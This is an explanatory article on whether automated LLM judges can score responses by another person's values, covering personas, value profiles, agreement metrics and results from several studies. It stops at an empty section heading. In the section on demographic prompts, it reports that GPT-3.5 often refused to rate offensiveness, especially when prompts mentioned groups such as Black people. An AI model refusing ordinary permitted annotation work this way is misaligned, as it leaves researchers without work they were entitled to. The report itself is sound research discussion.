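# Can an automated judge score how well a response fits values the judge does not share?

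## What it means to grade by another person's values

An automated judge is a language model that grades language models' responses, either by scoring one response or by picking the better of two. Researchers and developers use these judges because human grading does not scale, and they mostly use them to grade general quality. Grading by the values of a particular person or group is harder. People disagree about religion, family, politics and much else, so a response that suits one reader can be a poor fit for another. The judge also has leanings of its own, so the question is whether it can grade by values that differ from them.

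In an invented example, a religious, tradition-minded woman asks a chatbot whether duty to her family should come before her career. Answer A treats care for parents and children as the centre of a good life and advises her to fit work around it. Answer B advises her to protect her career and share the care with her siblings. The judge has to pick the answer that suits her. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran 165,888 comparisons much like this one, with questions such as "Do you consider family important?" and a description of the user. Without the description, the six judges tested largely agreed in favouring answers on which God matters little, national pride is low and authority deserves no extra respect. A judge like them would start out closer to Answer B, though all six are models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may lean differently.

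### How an automated judge works

The judge receives instructions, the question, and one or two responses as a block of text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints plain templates for both formats. In the single-response template, the judge gives its reasoning and then a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In the template for pairs, the judge chooses the better response. Some judges also receive a reference answer, which helps mainly with factual questions.

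These templates contain nothing about the person who asked. The longer prompt in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) instructs the model to act as "an impartial judge", lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and warns against favouring long answers or whichever answer comes first. A judge given that prompt still has to decide what a helpful answer about family duty looks like, with little to guide it except its own leanings.

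To grade for a target person (the person whose values should decide the score), a judge needs a description of that person in its prompt. This can be a persona, a short description that usually gives demographic facts and a few traits from which the judge must infer the values, or a value profile, which states the values directly. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, note that a profile can come from a survey or from a language model that infers it from the person's past ratings. The instruction also changes to refer to the target person. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, told the judge to select the response "that the user would most likely prefer" and to add a certainty level from 1 to 100.

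All of this describes a prompted judge, a general-purpose model that takes its criteria from the prompt. A reward model takes them from its training data, as *JudgeStealer* (2026) explains, and usually gives no reasons. Developers collect pairs of responses in which someone preferred one to the other, then train the model to output a number R(q, a) for question q and response a, higher for the preferred response. In the usual Bradley–Terry form, the probability that response a beats response b is

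$$\sigma\big(R(q,a) - R(q,b)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Scores of 2 and 1 give the first response a 73% chance of winning. Training raises this probability for the preferred responses across the whole dataset, so whoever labelled the pairs has settled what "better" means. Developers can still place a value profile in front of the question, and Ghate and colleagues did so with two reward models. But they note that reward models originally learned from an "average annotator", which is not much help to a woman whose views are far from the average.

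*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists model comparison, reward modelling and benchmark construction as the main uses of a judge's verdicts. On a benchmark, a judge's leaning skews the ranking of models. In training, the effect goes further because the model changes to earn better verdicts. A judge that scores answers can supply the reward directly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a scheme for a judge that compares answers. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's reward is its average win rate against the others. (This took roughly six times as long as training with a scoring judge on the same hardware.) If the judge keeps preferring answers like B, the model learns to write answers like B for everybody, and the woman may never see an answer like A.

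### Three tasks that look alike

Grading a response by another person's values can mean checking it against the values they have stated, predicting which response they would choose, or estimating how people like them would judge it on average. These tasks have different correct answers.

When the task is to check a response against a person's stated values, the profile of those values is the standard, and nobody needs to consult the person. Ghate and colleagues took this approach by having a language model write two answers reflecting opposite poles of a survey statement, so the profile determined which answer was correct. They concede that real preferences depend on context and sometimes contradict what people say they value.

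A prediction of someone's preferences is tested against what that person actually picks. Much of the evidence here comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which records the stated preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries alongside their ratings of live answers from 21 language models. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used 29,347 of those rated responses to test whether people reward what they say matters to them, and found that they partly do. Participants who prioritised an attribute such as factuality favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but did not favour responses that scored higher on text measures designed to capture it. Length, formatting and refusal language, which were not in the survey, tracked the ratings at least as closely as those text measures did.

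Personal information also did little to help prediction, improving it by at most 0.13 percentage points on held-out choices, while a stronger model of all participants pooled together improved it by 1.11 points. This is partly because the data on each person was limited. The median participant held only six conversations. Most of the surveyed priorities also concern qualities of AI responses, such as fluency or safety, rather than beliefs about God or family, so the result applies to the woman's case only by analogy. But *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found something similar. People conveyed their preferences to an AI better through choices than through written statements, apparently because they had trouble putting the preferences into words.

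For a group, the target is a number. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, define it for an item x and a group g as

$$f^*(x,g) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P_g}[Y_h(x)],$$

the expected judgement, between 0 and 1, of a member h drawn at random from the group. Their main example is the share of women, men or non-binary people who would find a given comment toxic. Estimating how others would judge, as opposed to giving one's own judgement, is perspective-taking. The average may match no individual: if 60% of a group prefer Answer A, the target is 0.6, while each member's own choice is 0 or 1. Sorensen and colleagues warn that sorting people into groups can flatten the disagreement inside each group, which is a real cost if the judge is supposed to serve one person in it.

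Suppose the judge picks Answer A for the woman, whose profile says that God is very important in her life and that children should learn obedience. If the task is to check answers against her stated values, A is correct. But she picks B, because A ran to four stiff paragraphs, while B was short and kind and suggested sharing the care with her siblings, which had not occurred to her. The judge is therefore wrong if the task is to predict her choice. If 60% of women with her background would choose A, the judge has correctly identified the majority's choice, but treating its verdict as an estimate that all of them would choose A gives a figure 40 points too high. A reported accuracy means little unless we know which of these tasks the judge was scored on.

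### First-person and third-person labels

Researchers measure a judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with labels, and it matters who made the labels. A first-person label, such as the woman's own choice of B, comes from someone who holds the values in question, while a third-person label comes from someone else working from a description of her. Dong and colleagues draw this distinction and treat first-person judgements as the gold standard for personalisation.

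Third-person labels are guesses, and they can be inaccurate. Dong and colleagues asked crowdworkers to infer 300 answers to two-option survey questions from descriptions of the respondents. The majority vote of three crowdworkers matched the real answer in 63.3% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that both people and language models often misread the emotions that writers had reported for their own texts. So when a judge agrees with third-person labels, it may only have made the same guess as other outsiders.

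The sound way to measure a group's average view is to collect many first-person labels and take the mean. Amin and colleagues used comments that at least 50 members of the relevant group had rated for themselves. A woman who estimates what percentage of women would object to a comment is perspective-taking, even though she belongs to the group, and her estimate can be wrong in a way that her own reaction cannot.

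Checks against stated values are a special case, because the way researchers build the test determines the label. Three annotators on Ghate and colleagues' team read 200 of the generated answers to check that each expressed the intended value. Third-person labels are less of a problem here, since the task is to compare one text with another.

### Measures of agreement

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes the common practice of evaluating a judge by its accuracy when it compares pairs of responses, and by its correlation with human ratings when it scores single responses. Studies of agreement also use Cohen's kappa, and studies of group averages use mean squared error.

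Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels, and it must be compared with chance. An accuracy of 70% is 20 points above chance with two options, but about 37 points above chance with three. The experiments of He and colleagues had three options because "neutral" was a valid choice. A judge can also beat chance without using the profile if one response in each pair is plainly better written, and Dong and colleagues suspect that many PRISM pairs are like this.

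Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for the amount that two raters would reach by luck given how often each uses each label:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by luck. If a judge and a person each choose A 90% of the time, luck alone gives 82% agreement, so an observed 85% yields a kappa of only about 0.17.

Rank correlation compares orderings and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). A judge that scores three responses 9, 8 and 7 has a rank correlation of 1 with a person who scores them 6, 3 and 1, even though the person likes them less. The correlation also depends on what one ranks. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users put whole models in roughly the same order as people did, but fell far short of people's own consistency on individual judgements.

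Mean squared error is the average of (estimate − true value)². If 60% of a group prefer Answer A, the squared error is 0.01 for an estimate of 70% and 0.16 for an estimate of 100%.

### Where a verdict can go wrong

A wrong verdict does not reveal which step failed, and there are at least four candidates.

The judge first has to read the profile. Ghate and colleagues took their profiles from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world the same questions about religion, family, work and politics and had about 94,000 respondents in its seventh wave. A full profile runs to about 200 statements, and real people's answers don't fit neatly under one political label. One sample respondent would not want homosexuals as neighbours, yet agrees that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. The same person believes that immigration fills important vacancies and that it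 increases crime. A judge that reduces this profile to "conservative" or "liberal" loses information about the person's values.

The judge then has to pick out what is relevant. The question in that sample is "Should I believe in God?", and the most relevant statement is that God is not important in the person's life. The lines around it are about confidence in the World Trade Organization, robberies in the neighbourhood and membership of sports clubs. Ghate and colleagues found that judges often miss the relevant lines in a long profile.

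The judge also has to identify the position each response expresses, which is rarely stated outright. The instructions for these test answers forbade any mention of the survey statement and allowed the stance to appear in a short example. On abortion, the worse-fitting answer was sometimes just the more neutral one. In the woman's case, the judge would have to notice that "share the care with your siblings" treats a duty as something that can be divided, which only some traditions accept.

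Judges can agree about a response's attributes but weigh them differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 judges for overall verdicts on pairs of responses and, separately, for comparisons on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. They then excluded two judges that were strongly influenced by the order of the responses. When two of the remaining judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. On one pair of home-workout plans, the 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which plan was better, though all of them found the same plan more specific. Agreement was lower on some attributes, and fell to 64.2% on factual accuracy when judges chose different winners. Agreement about clarity or detail also doesn't show that judges would agree on how much an answer respects family duty.

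Even when a prompt lists the criteria, the judge still determines how much each one counts, as Cao and colleagues observe. To settle the weighting, the prompt also needs a trade-off rule that states which consideration takes priority when two conflict. Ghate and colleagues included such a rule in some of their prompts, putting fit with the user's values ahead of style. Under that rule, the stiff but dutiful Answer A beats the kind and short Answer B, even though the woman did not choose A.

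## Judging from a persona or a demographic description

A persona is usually the easiest description to give a judge, because many datasets already record people's age, sex, country and education, whereas a value profile needs a long questionnaire or a history of past judgements. But a persona for the woman who asked about family and career might read "female, 52, married, Catholic, secondary education". That doesn't mention duty to parents, so the judge has to guess her view of it from what it has learned about people like her.

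### How persona prompting works

Researchers first choose which facts about a person to include in the persona. For PRISM, Dong and colleagues used nine: age, sex, race, country of birth, country of residence, employment, education, marital status and religion. They added these to the judge's prompt and recorded its choice. Some researchers instead read the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer, which gives a spread of opinion rather than a single verdict. With either method, researchers then compare the result with first-person labels. A second run without the persona shows how much the persona adds.

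Researchers instruct the judge either to answer as the person or to predict what the person would prefer. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had judges rate texts as if they were an annotator with a given profile. They also tried an interview-style prompt, borrowed from Lutz and colleagues, in which the annotator states the facts in the profile. Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, asked for a prediction: "How offensive does a White person think the following text is?" Dong and colleagues also asked for a prediction.

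A judge that role-plays a person may change how it grades as well as which values it applies. For example, it may grade more harshly or claim to be more certain because the character would. A judge that predicts the person's rating is supposed to consider their perspective while keeping its own standpoint. With either method, the verdict will be wrong if the model has the wrong picture of the person.

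### What the persona adds

Dong and colleagues ran an early test of persona-based judging against first-person labels. They used four models that are now old: GPT-4 (apparently the May 2024 version of GPT-4o), GPT-3.5, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. GPT-4 did best on average, and the table gives its accuracy on the four datasets. Every item offers two options, so guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset | What the judge had to pick | With persona | Without persona |
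|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | The reply that the described person wrote | 94.6% | Not possible |
| PRISM | The AI response that the person scored higher | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| OpinionQA | The person's answer to a survey question | 63.5% | 57.5% |
| Empathetic Conversation | The essay that the person wrote about a news story | 59.1% | 49.8% |

(The paper attributes the comparison with and without a persona to Command R+, but its with-persona figures are identical to GPT-4's, so this is probably a labelling slip.)

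The 94.6% on Personal Reddit is weak evidence of personalisation. In that dataset, one reply openly reflects facts in the persona and the other does not. In Dong and colleagues' example, the persona enjoys outdoor activities, and one reply is about loving hiking while the other is about watching films indoors. The judge can choose between them by matching the reply to the persona's text, without inferring what the person values.

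OpinionQA comes closer to values. It contains Americans' answers to Pew Research surveys, from which the team took 15 two-option questions and 200 respondents for each. Empathetic Conversation was the hardest, perhaps because its news stories are so upsetting that most people react to them in similar ways. But the judge grades AI responses only in PRISM, where the persona raised accuracy by just 4.3 points. The judge achieved about four fifths of its margin over guessing without any information about the person. The pairs of responses were also among the clearer ones, since the team had excluded pairs that a participant scored within 10 points of each other.

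Dong and colleagues blame persona sparsity, their term for the problem that the facts in a persona may not bear on the question at hand. Knowing that someone is a doctor tells you little about which drinks they like. Adding facts helps only if they are relevant, and it is hard to know in advance which ones will be. The woman's religion might help a judge decide between the two answers about family duty, but it would help little if she had asked for help with a spreadsheet. Even on family duty, many married 52-year-old Catholics would tell her to protect her career.

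### Stated confidence as a filter

A good judge should indicate when a persona is uninformative. Adding a "tie" option did not achieve this, because the models rarely chose it. Dong and colleagues therefore used the certainty level that the judge gave with each verdict. Their prompt reserved levels of 81 and above for cases where the profile provides direct and explicit evidence, and they treated verdicts with a certainty of at least 80 as confident.

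On PRISM, GPT-4 was right in 90.8% of its confident verdicts and 70.3% of the others, but it was confident in only 120 of 991 cases, or 12%. On OpinionQA it was confident in 480 of 3,015 cases, and was right in 80.4% of those and 60.2% of the rest. On Empathetic Conversation it was confident four times in about 500. Keeping only the confident verdicts therefore leaves most cases unjudged. That may be acceptable for a developer who only wants a few reliable comparisons. It is more of a problem in training, where a reward based on the confident verdicts would come mostly from the users whose preferences are easiest to guess.

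How well the method works also depends on the model. GPT-3.5 was confident in 97% of its OpinionQA verdicts, and these were slightly less accurate than the remaining 3%. Llama 3 was confident in about three quarters of the PRISM cases and got 75.3% of them right. Anyone using the filter with a newer judge would first have to check that judge's stated confidence against first-person labels.

The judge's high accuracy on confident cases might come from one response being much better written rather than from the persona. Dong and colleagues tested this by removing facts from the persona. With only location, education and ethnicity, GPT-4 was confident in 115 PRISM cases and right in 90.4% of them. With any one of these facts alone, it was never confident, and its accuracy fell to between 59% and 61%. This suggests that its confidence depends on how much information it has about the person.

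But two details complicate that reading. The accuracy of about 60% with a single fact is below the 68.5% that the judge reached with no persona, so the fact may have misled it. The single-fact runs also covered fewer cases, so the figures are not fully comparable. And in the study's June 2024 preprint, Dong and colleagues reported a run in which the judge was given only the person's religion, which they considered one of the less important facts. GPT-4 was confident in 92 cases and right in 81 of them (88%), nearly as accurate as with the full persona. The published version replaced this run with the three single-fact runs. A cleaner test would be to judge the 120 confident cases again without the persona. If accuracy stayed near 90%, the persona would not explain the high accuracy.

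In the same study, GPT-4 matched 62.3% of 300 OpinionQA answers and the crowdworkers' majority vote matched 63.3%, so GPT-4 did about as well as people who had the same description. Dong and colleagues add that GPT-4 beat the crowdworkers on high-confidence items, by 79.2% to 71.4%. But those figures come from 48 items for GPT-4 and 42 for the crowdworkers, which may not be the same ones. The gap of 8 points is smaller than its standard error of about 9 points, so it could easily be due to chance. An appendix reports 144 confident GPT-4 verdicts, but these appear to be the same 48 counted three times.

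Matching the crowdworkers is also a low bar, because two of them agreed only about 60% of the time. This suggests that people, too, had to guess a lot from the description.

### Can a model learn what demographics predict?

Persona sparsity is one explanation for these results. Another is that the persona held enough information and the models of 2024 failed to use it. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) looked into this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B for the task, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people. The ratings covered how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text seemed. Different versions of the model received the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the text with an arbitrary ID number for the rater.

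When the model predicted how people it had seen in training would rate new texts, demographic facts improved its predictions. The rater's ID number improved them far more, and adding the facts to the ID gained almost nothing. For people the model had never seen, the facts gave a negligible gain over the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the improvement for familiar raters came mainly from those with an unusual combination of attributes. If a dataset has only one Asian woman in her sixties with a graduate degree, those four facts identify her as an ID number would, so the model can memorise her rating habits without learning anything about Asian women in general.

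This is fairly strong support for persona sparsity. Even after training on thousands of examples of how these facts relate to ratings, the model learned almost nothing that carried over to raters it had not seen. However, it has only 8 billion parameters, and the supplementary check that gave similar results used Mistral 7B, which is also small. The four facts also left out religion, which matters more than education for a question about God or family duty. Occhipinti and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that a rater's values or past judgements predict new judgements better than demographic labels do.

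### Demographic prompts without training

Most developers add demographics to a judge's prompt rather than train the judge on them. Sun and colleagues tested this approach with nine models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on ratings of how offensive Reddit comments are and how polite emails are. The ratings come from POPQUORN, a dataset with a demographically representative sample of Americans. For each text, they measured how far the model's rating was from each group's ratings (men, women, and White, Black or Asian people), with and without the group's name in the prompt.

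Naming the group in the prompt had no consistent effect. It helped GPT-3.5 predict how offensive Black participants would find a comment but made no difference to GPT-4, and it increased both models' errors in predicting the same group's politeness ratings. Some of this may be due to safety training rather than a lack of knowledge about the group. GPT-3.5 often refused to give a rating, especially for offensiveness and when the prompt mentioned groups such as Black people.

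Occhipinti and colleagues ran a larger and more recent test in September 2026, with 23 open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral, OLMo and Qwen families. They used 43,402 ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy on five-point scales. Instead of comparing averages, they compared the judge's whole distribution of probability over the five points, *p*, with the distribution of the group's ratings, *q*:

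$$s(p,q) = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\Big|\sum_{j\le k} p_j - \sum_{j\le k} q_j\Big|$$

The sum measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and 0 means that all of the judge's probability is at one end of the scale and all of the group's is at the other.

One of their examples shows why averages are not enough. Four men and four women rated a Reddit comment hoping that "old pseudo-religious" politicians would stop telling women what to do with their bodies. The men all chose the second or third point on the scale. Two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle, and one found it very offensive. The two groups have exactly the same average. When Llama 70B received a man's profile, it scored 0.91 against the men's ratings. With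 a woman's profile, it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and scored 0.67 against the women's. From the published probabilities, the scores without any profile work out at 0.76 and 0.64, so the woman's profile hardly helped. The judge gave one supposedly female opinion where the women had several. (Four people per group is a tiny sample, so this is only an illustration.)

Across the whole dataset, the effect of adding a profile depended on the model's training. It improved 10 of 11 base models, which have only learned to continue text. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests and are the kind people normally use as judges, it helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged. The average effect on these 12 was roughly zero, with small gains for some groups, such as White people and men, and losses for minority groups. Larger models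 matched people's ratings better overall but gained no more from the profile (the correlation between model size and the profile's effect was 0.016). All 23 models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, so a much stronger judge might behave differently, but nothing within this range suggests that scale alone would fix the problem.

The study also explains how a persona can seem to work when it doesn't. On a scale from 0 to 1, women's offensiveness ratings averaged only 0.003 above the overall mean, so giving a judge a woman's profile should hardly have changed its ratings, but instruction-tuned judges raised theirs by 0.039. Profiles tended to raise offensiveness ratings regardless of the group, and the more a profile raised a judge's ratings, the further the judge moved from the group (a correlation of −0.93).

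On politeness, the same kind of shift helped somewhat. The judges' ratings had started out too low, averaging 0.38 against 0.58 for people, so a profile that raised them also brought them closer to the group's. But only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the judge in the direction in which the group differed from everyone else. A developer who saw the better score might conclude that the judge had reproduced the group's views, when it had only stopped underrating politeness in general. Running the judge with the wrong persona would help to detect this. If a young man's profile improves the match with older women's ratings as much as their own profile does, the improvement doesn't come from the persona's content.

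Sun and colleagues asked models for predictions, while Occhipinti and colleagues asked for role-play. Both used the POPQUORN ratings for offensiveness and politeness, and neither wording gave a reliable gain. The studies used different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of wording, but the results give little reason to expect that rewording the instruction would make a demographic persona help.

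### Do different personas produce different judgements?

A judge that serves many people should give different judgments when their personas differ. Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* with Llama 2 13B, which is now a very old model. They wrote personas from the available descriptions of the people who had labelled two datasets. In one, three Muslims or immigrants and three researchers with a Western background had checked 1,120 tweets about Brexit for hate speech. In the other, eight experts in gender studies had checked about 4,000 conversations with chatbots for abuse.

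The personas agreed with each other much more than the people had. On the tweets, Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among several raters and corrects for chance, was 0.35 for the people and 0.81 for the personas. On the conversations, it was 0.65 for the people and 0.91 for the personas. The personas' figures are for a temperature of 0, the setting at which a model's output is least random. At a temperature of 0.8, their alpha fell to 0.58 on the tweets and 0.60 on the conversations, so random variation created more disagreement than the differences between personas did.

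The disagreement that remained didn't follow the descriptions closely either. A persona of a male Muslim migrant matched two annotators from the Western group, and seven of the eight experts aligned to some degree with one persona, a white British woman called Olivia. Some human disagreement is carelessness, which a model need not reproduce, so the gap in agreement overstates how much perspective was lost. But if the judge gives nearly the same verdict for everyone, it is hardly judging by each person's values.

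Demographic groups may differ too little for persona prompting to matter. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) collected 75,223 labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash on four datasets about toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. They gave the models no persona, so their results concern default leanings. The estimated probabilities of a model agreeing with one demographic group over another all fell between 0.46 and 0.55. Disagreement among the annotators predicted a model's agreement with them far better than their gender, race or education did. Brown and colleagues conclude that persona prompting offers little benefit and might add stereotypes.

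Part of that result is arithmetic, because if ten annotators split five to five on whether a comment is toxic, any verdict matches exactly half of them, whoever they are. The topic also matters, since groups that react similarly to a rude comment may still disagree strongly about God or family duty. Even when differences between groups are small, people within each group can differ widely, so group membership is a poor guide to an individual's views, which is persona sparsity again.

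Sun and colleagues and Occhipinti and colleagues both found that judges lean towards White people by default. Brown and colleagues found the same lean on the POPQUORN ratings, but their models agreed more with non-white annotators on a different toxicity dataset. The lean may therefore depend partly on who rated the texts and what they rated, so a developer can't assume it will have the same direction on new material.

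### Expert and personality personas for the judge

Some developers give the judge a persona, such as an experienced professional, hoping it will grade better. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) tested this in dietetics and mental health. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to 25 questions in each field, once with its ordinary prompt and once with an instruction to act as an expert dietitian or clinical psychologist. Ten dietitians and ten lay people also compared the dietetics pairs, and ten psychologists and ten lay people compared the mental health pairs.

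| Who agrees with the judge | Ordinary prompt | Expert persona |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 64% | 68% |
| Psychologists | 60% | 64% |
| Lay people, either field | 80% | 76% |

The judge moved towards the experts and away from everyone else, as you would hope if the persona worked. But with 25 questions, each question accounts for 4 percentage points, so each of these shifts may reflect one changed verdict. The results without a persona are more informative, because they show that the judge started much closer to lay people than to experts. The experts agreed with each other 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health, more often than they agreed with the judge, with or without the persona.

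A judge told to be a psychologist may also grade by what people imagine psychologists want. With the persona, the judge's agreement with psychologists on which answer was clearer fell from 70% to 40%, though this rests on very few items. The written explanations suggest that the judge tended to equate clarity with detail, whereas psychologists preferred short answers that wouldn't overwhelm a worried reader. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the expert persona led the judge to favour more technical answers.

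Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, had five models grade how relevant a text passage is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. They prompted each model with high or low levels of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The low-agreeableness persona, for example, speaks frankly, questions others' motives and is willing to point out flaws.

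That disagreeable persona most consistently brought the judges closest to human labels. With DeepSeek-v3, it raised Cohen's kappa from 0.275 to 0.308 on one dataset. High conscientiousness worked better for GPT-4o on the same dataset, and high neuroticism worked better for Llama 3 8B on another. The study didn't match the personas to the personalities of the people who made the labels, so the gains aren't evidence that the judge took on those people's perspective. Chen and colleagues suggest that a critical attitude helps the judge distinguish levels of relevance. The persona may also just make the judge stricter, which would bring any overly generous judge closer to the human labels, much as a general upward shift improved the politeness ratings.

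Their results on confidence matter for anyone who wants to combine role-play with a confidence filter. After each verdict, the judge stated its confidence from 0 to 100 while still in character. Chen and colleagues scored this with a measure that combines average confidence on correct verdicts, $R_U$, with one minus average confidence on wrong verdicts, $R_O$:

$$\text{HMR} = \frac{2R_O R_U}{R_O + R_U}$$

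where confidence runs from 0 to 1. The persona with low conscientiousness, which procrastinates and forgets tasks, scored best. This may seem to make it the most self-aware judge, but the measure also rewards modesty. A judge with an average confidence of 0.9 when right and 0.8 when wrong scores about 0.33. If it lowers both figures by 0.3, it scores about 0.55, although its confidence separates right from wrong verdicts no better than before.

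The anxious persona, with high neuroticism, was less confident even when it was correct, so stated certainty can reflect the character as well as the evidence. If a developer asks a judge to answer as an anxious user and then discards every verdict with a stated certainty below 80, the filter may remove verdicts because of the user's temperament, even if the persona is informative. Asking the judge to make a prediction about the user should reduce this risk, since the judge is then not asked to answer in character.

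## Judging from written values and past judgements

A developer who knows more about the target person than a persona contains can give the judge a value profile or some of the person's earlier judgements. For the woman who asked about family and career, a profile might contain the line "puts duty to parents before personal ambition". The earlier judgements might be eight pairs of answers, each marked with the one she preferred, and the judge would have to work out the pattern in her choices.

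### Turning ratings into a profile

Most people have never written down their values for a judge to read. Sorensen and colleagues therefore had a language model, which they call the encoder, write each person's profile from ratings the person had already given. They gave the encoder some of those ratings and told it to write a bulleted list of values or beliefs the person may hold. They allowed it to speculate and told it to include general beliefs that could apply in other situations. One profile from a dataset on toxic chatbot conversations includes the lines "Focus on intent rather than impact" and "Narrow definition of toxicity".

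The judge is a separate model, the decoder, which receives the profile and a new item and outputs a probability for each possible rating. Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B as the decoder on half of the people in each dataset and tested it on the other half, using five random splits, so it can't do well by memorising anyone's habits. They also divided each person's ratings, so that the encoder wrote the profile from one part and the decoder had to predict the other. The labels are therefore first-person, meaning that they come from the same person the profile describes.

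They did not train the encoder. Training it together with the decoder might have improved the predictions, but the profiles could have ended up with wording that helped the decoder and meant little to a human reader.

### Measuring how much a description helps

Accuracy only records whether the most probable rating was correct. Sorensen and colleagues wanted to know how much a description improves the probabilities themselves, so they adapted a measure called usable information. For a rater R and a description g(R), it is

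$$I(g(R) \to Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, g(R)),$$

where X is the item and Y the rating. Each H is a decoder's average loss on unseen ratings, and the loss on one rating is −ln p, where p is the probability that the decoder gave to the rating the person actually chose. One decoder, trained without any description, supplies the first term, and another, trained with the description, supplies the second. The unit is the nat.

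Suppose a decoder without a profile gives a probability of 0.5 to the woman's actual answer on family duty, for a loss of 0.693. With her profile, the probability rises to 0.7 and the loss falls to 0.357, a reduction of 0.336 nats. On another question the profile is misleading, and the probability drops from 0.5 to 0.3, which raises the loss by 0.511 nats. The average reduction over the two questions is −0.087 nats, so the decoder would have done better without the profile. The measure also depends on the decoder, since a true and relevant fact doesn't reduce the loss if the model can't use it.

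### What the profiles added

Sorensen and colleagues used six datasets, but two had fewer than 10,000 ratings and gave noisy results. The table shows accuracy on the four large ones. "Past ratings" means that the decoder received up to 32 of the person's own ratings (16 for DICES) in place of a profile. The last column is the usable information in the profile divided by that in the ratings. For OpinionQA, this is 0.117 nats divided by 0.158 nats.

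| Dataset | No description | All demographic facts | Profile by Gemini 1.5 Pro | Past ratings | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (US opinion surveys) | 52.0% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 62.3% | 74% |
| Hate speech in online comments | 70.5% | 70.7% | 74.8% | 76.3% | 76% |
| DICES (toxicity in chatbot conversations) | 71.8% | 71.6% | 75.7% | 77.0% | 71% |
| ValuePrism (moral judgements of actions) | 59.2% | None available | 77.3% | 77.9% | 94% |

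A short text profile kept at least 70% of the useful information in the ratings. It was about as useful as eight past ratings on OpinionQA, and between four and eight on the hate speech data and DICES.

Two of these percentages need some care. The team treated each value, right or duty in ValuePrism as a "rater", so the encoder only had to recover a single idea, which is much easier than describing a person. The DICES percentage would probably have been lower if the decoder had received all the ratings the encoder read. Each DICES rater had about 400 ratings, and according to the paper's appendix, the encoder read its whole share of these, while the decoder received at most 16.

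Demographic facts added almost nothing on the hate speech data or DICES, in line with the weak results for personas. They did help on OpinionQA, mostly because they included political ideology, which supplied 0.091 of their combined 0.128 nats. A person's sex supplied 0.002. But ideology is closer to a statement of values than to a demographic fact. Combining the profile with the demographic facts worked best on OpinionQA, where it did as well as the 32 past ratings.

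Giving the decoder more facts did not always help. On the hate speech data, knowing how important religion was to the rater gave 0.010 nats, but all 18 available facts gave only 0.003. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, found something similar when they used profiles to write advice rather than to judge it. Their profiles came directly from a questionnaire that scores people on 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for others. The rank correlation between the user's values and those a language model found in the advice was 0.131 with no personal information, 0.133 with demographics and 0.292 with the full profile. It rose to 0.372 when the prompt named only the two values that mattered most to that user and that question, along with up to two relevant values the user ranked low. Human readers saw a smaller effect,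 rating the presence of the two chosen values at 4.62 out of 6, compared with 4.44 for advice written without personal information.

The quality of a profile also depends on the model that writes it. On DICES, the decoder did worse with profiles written by Gemma 2 9B and 27B than with no profile, although the 27B model's profiles did slightly better than Gemini's on OpinionQA. All these models date from 2024, and a current model would probably write better profiles.

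PRISM, in which people chose between AI responses, is the dataset closest to a judge's usual work, but it is one of the two small ones. The decoder picked the preferred response 56.6% of the time without a description, 60.4% with a profile and 58.0% with eight past choices, each with a margin of error of about two points. The pairs were hard because each one set the preferred response against the runner-up. By the team's formula, the profile kept 220% of the information in the past choices, a figure that mostly reflects noise in the estimate. The evidence that profiles help is therefore good for survey opinions and toxicity ratings but weak for grading AI responses.

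### One profile for many people

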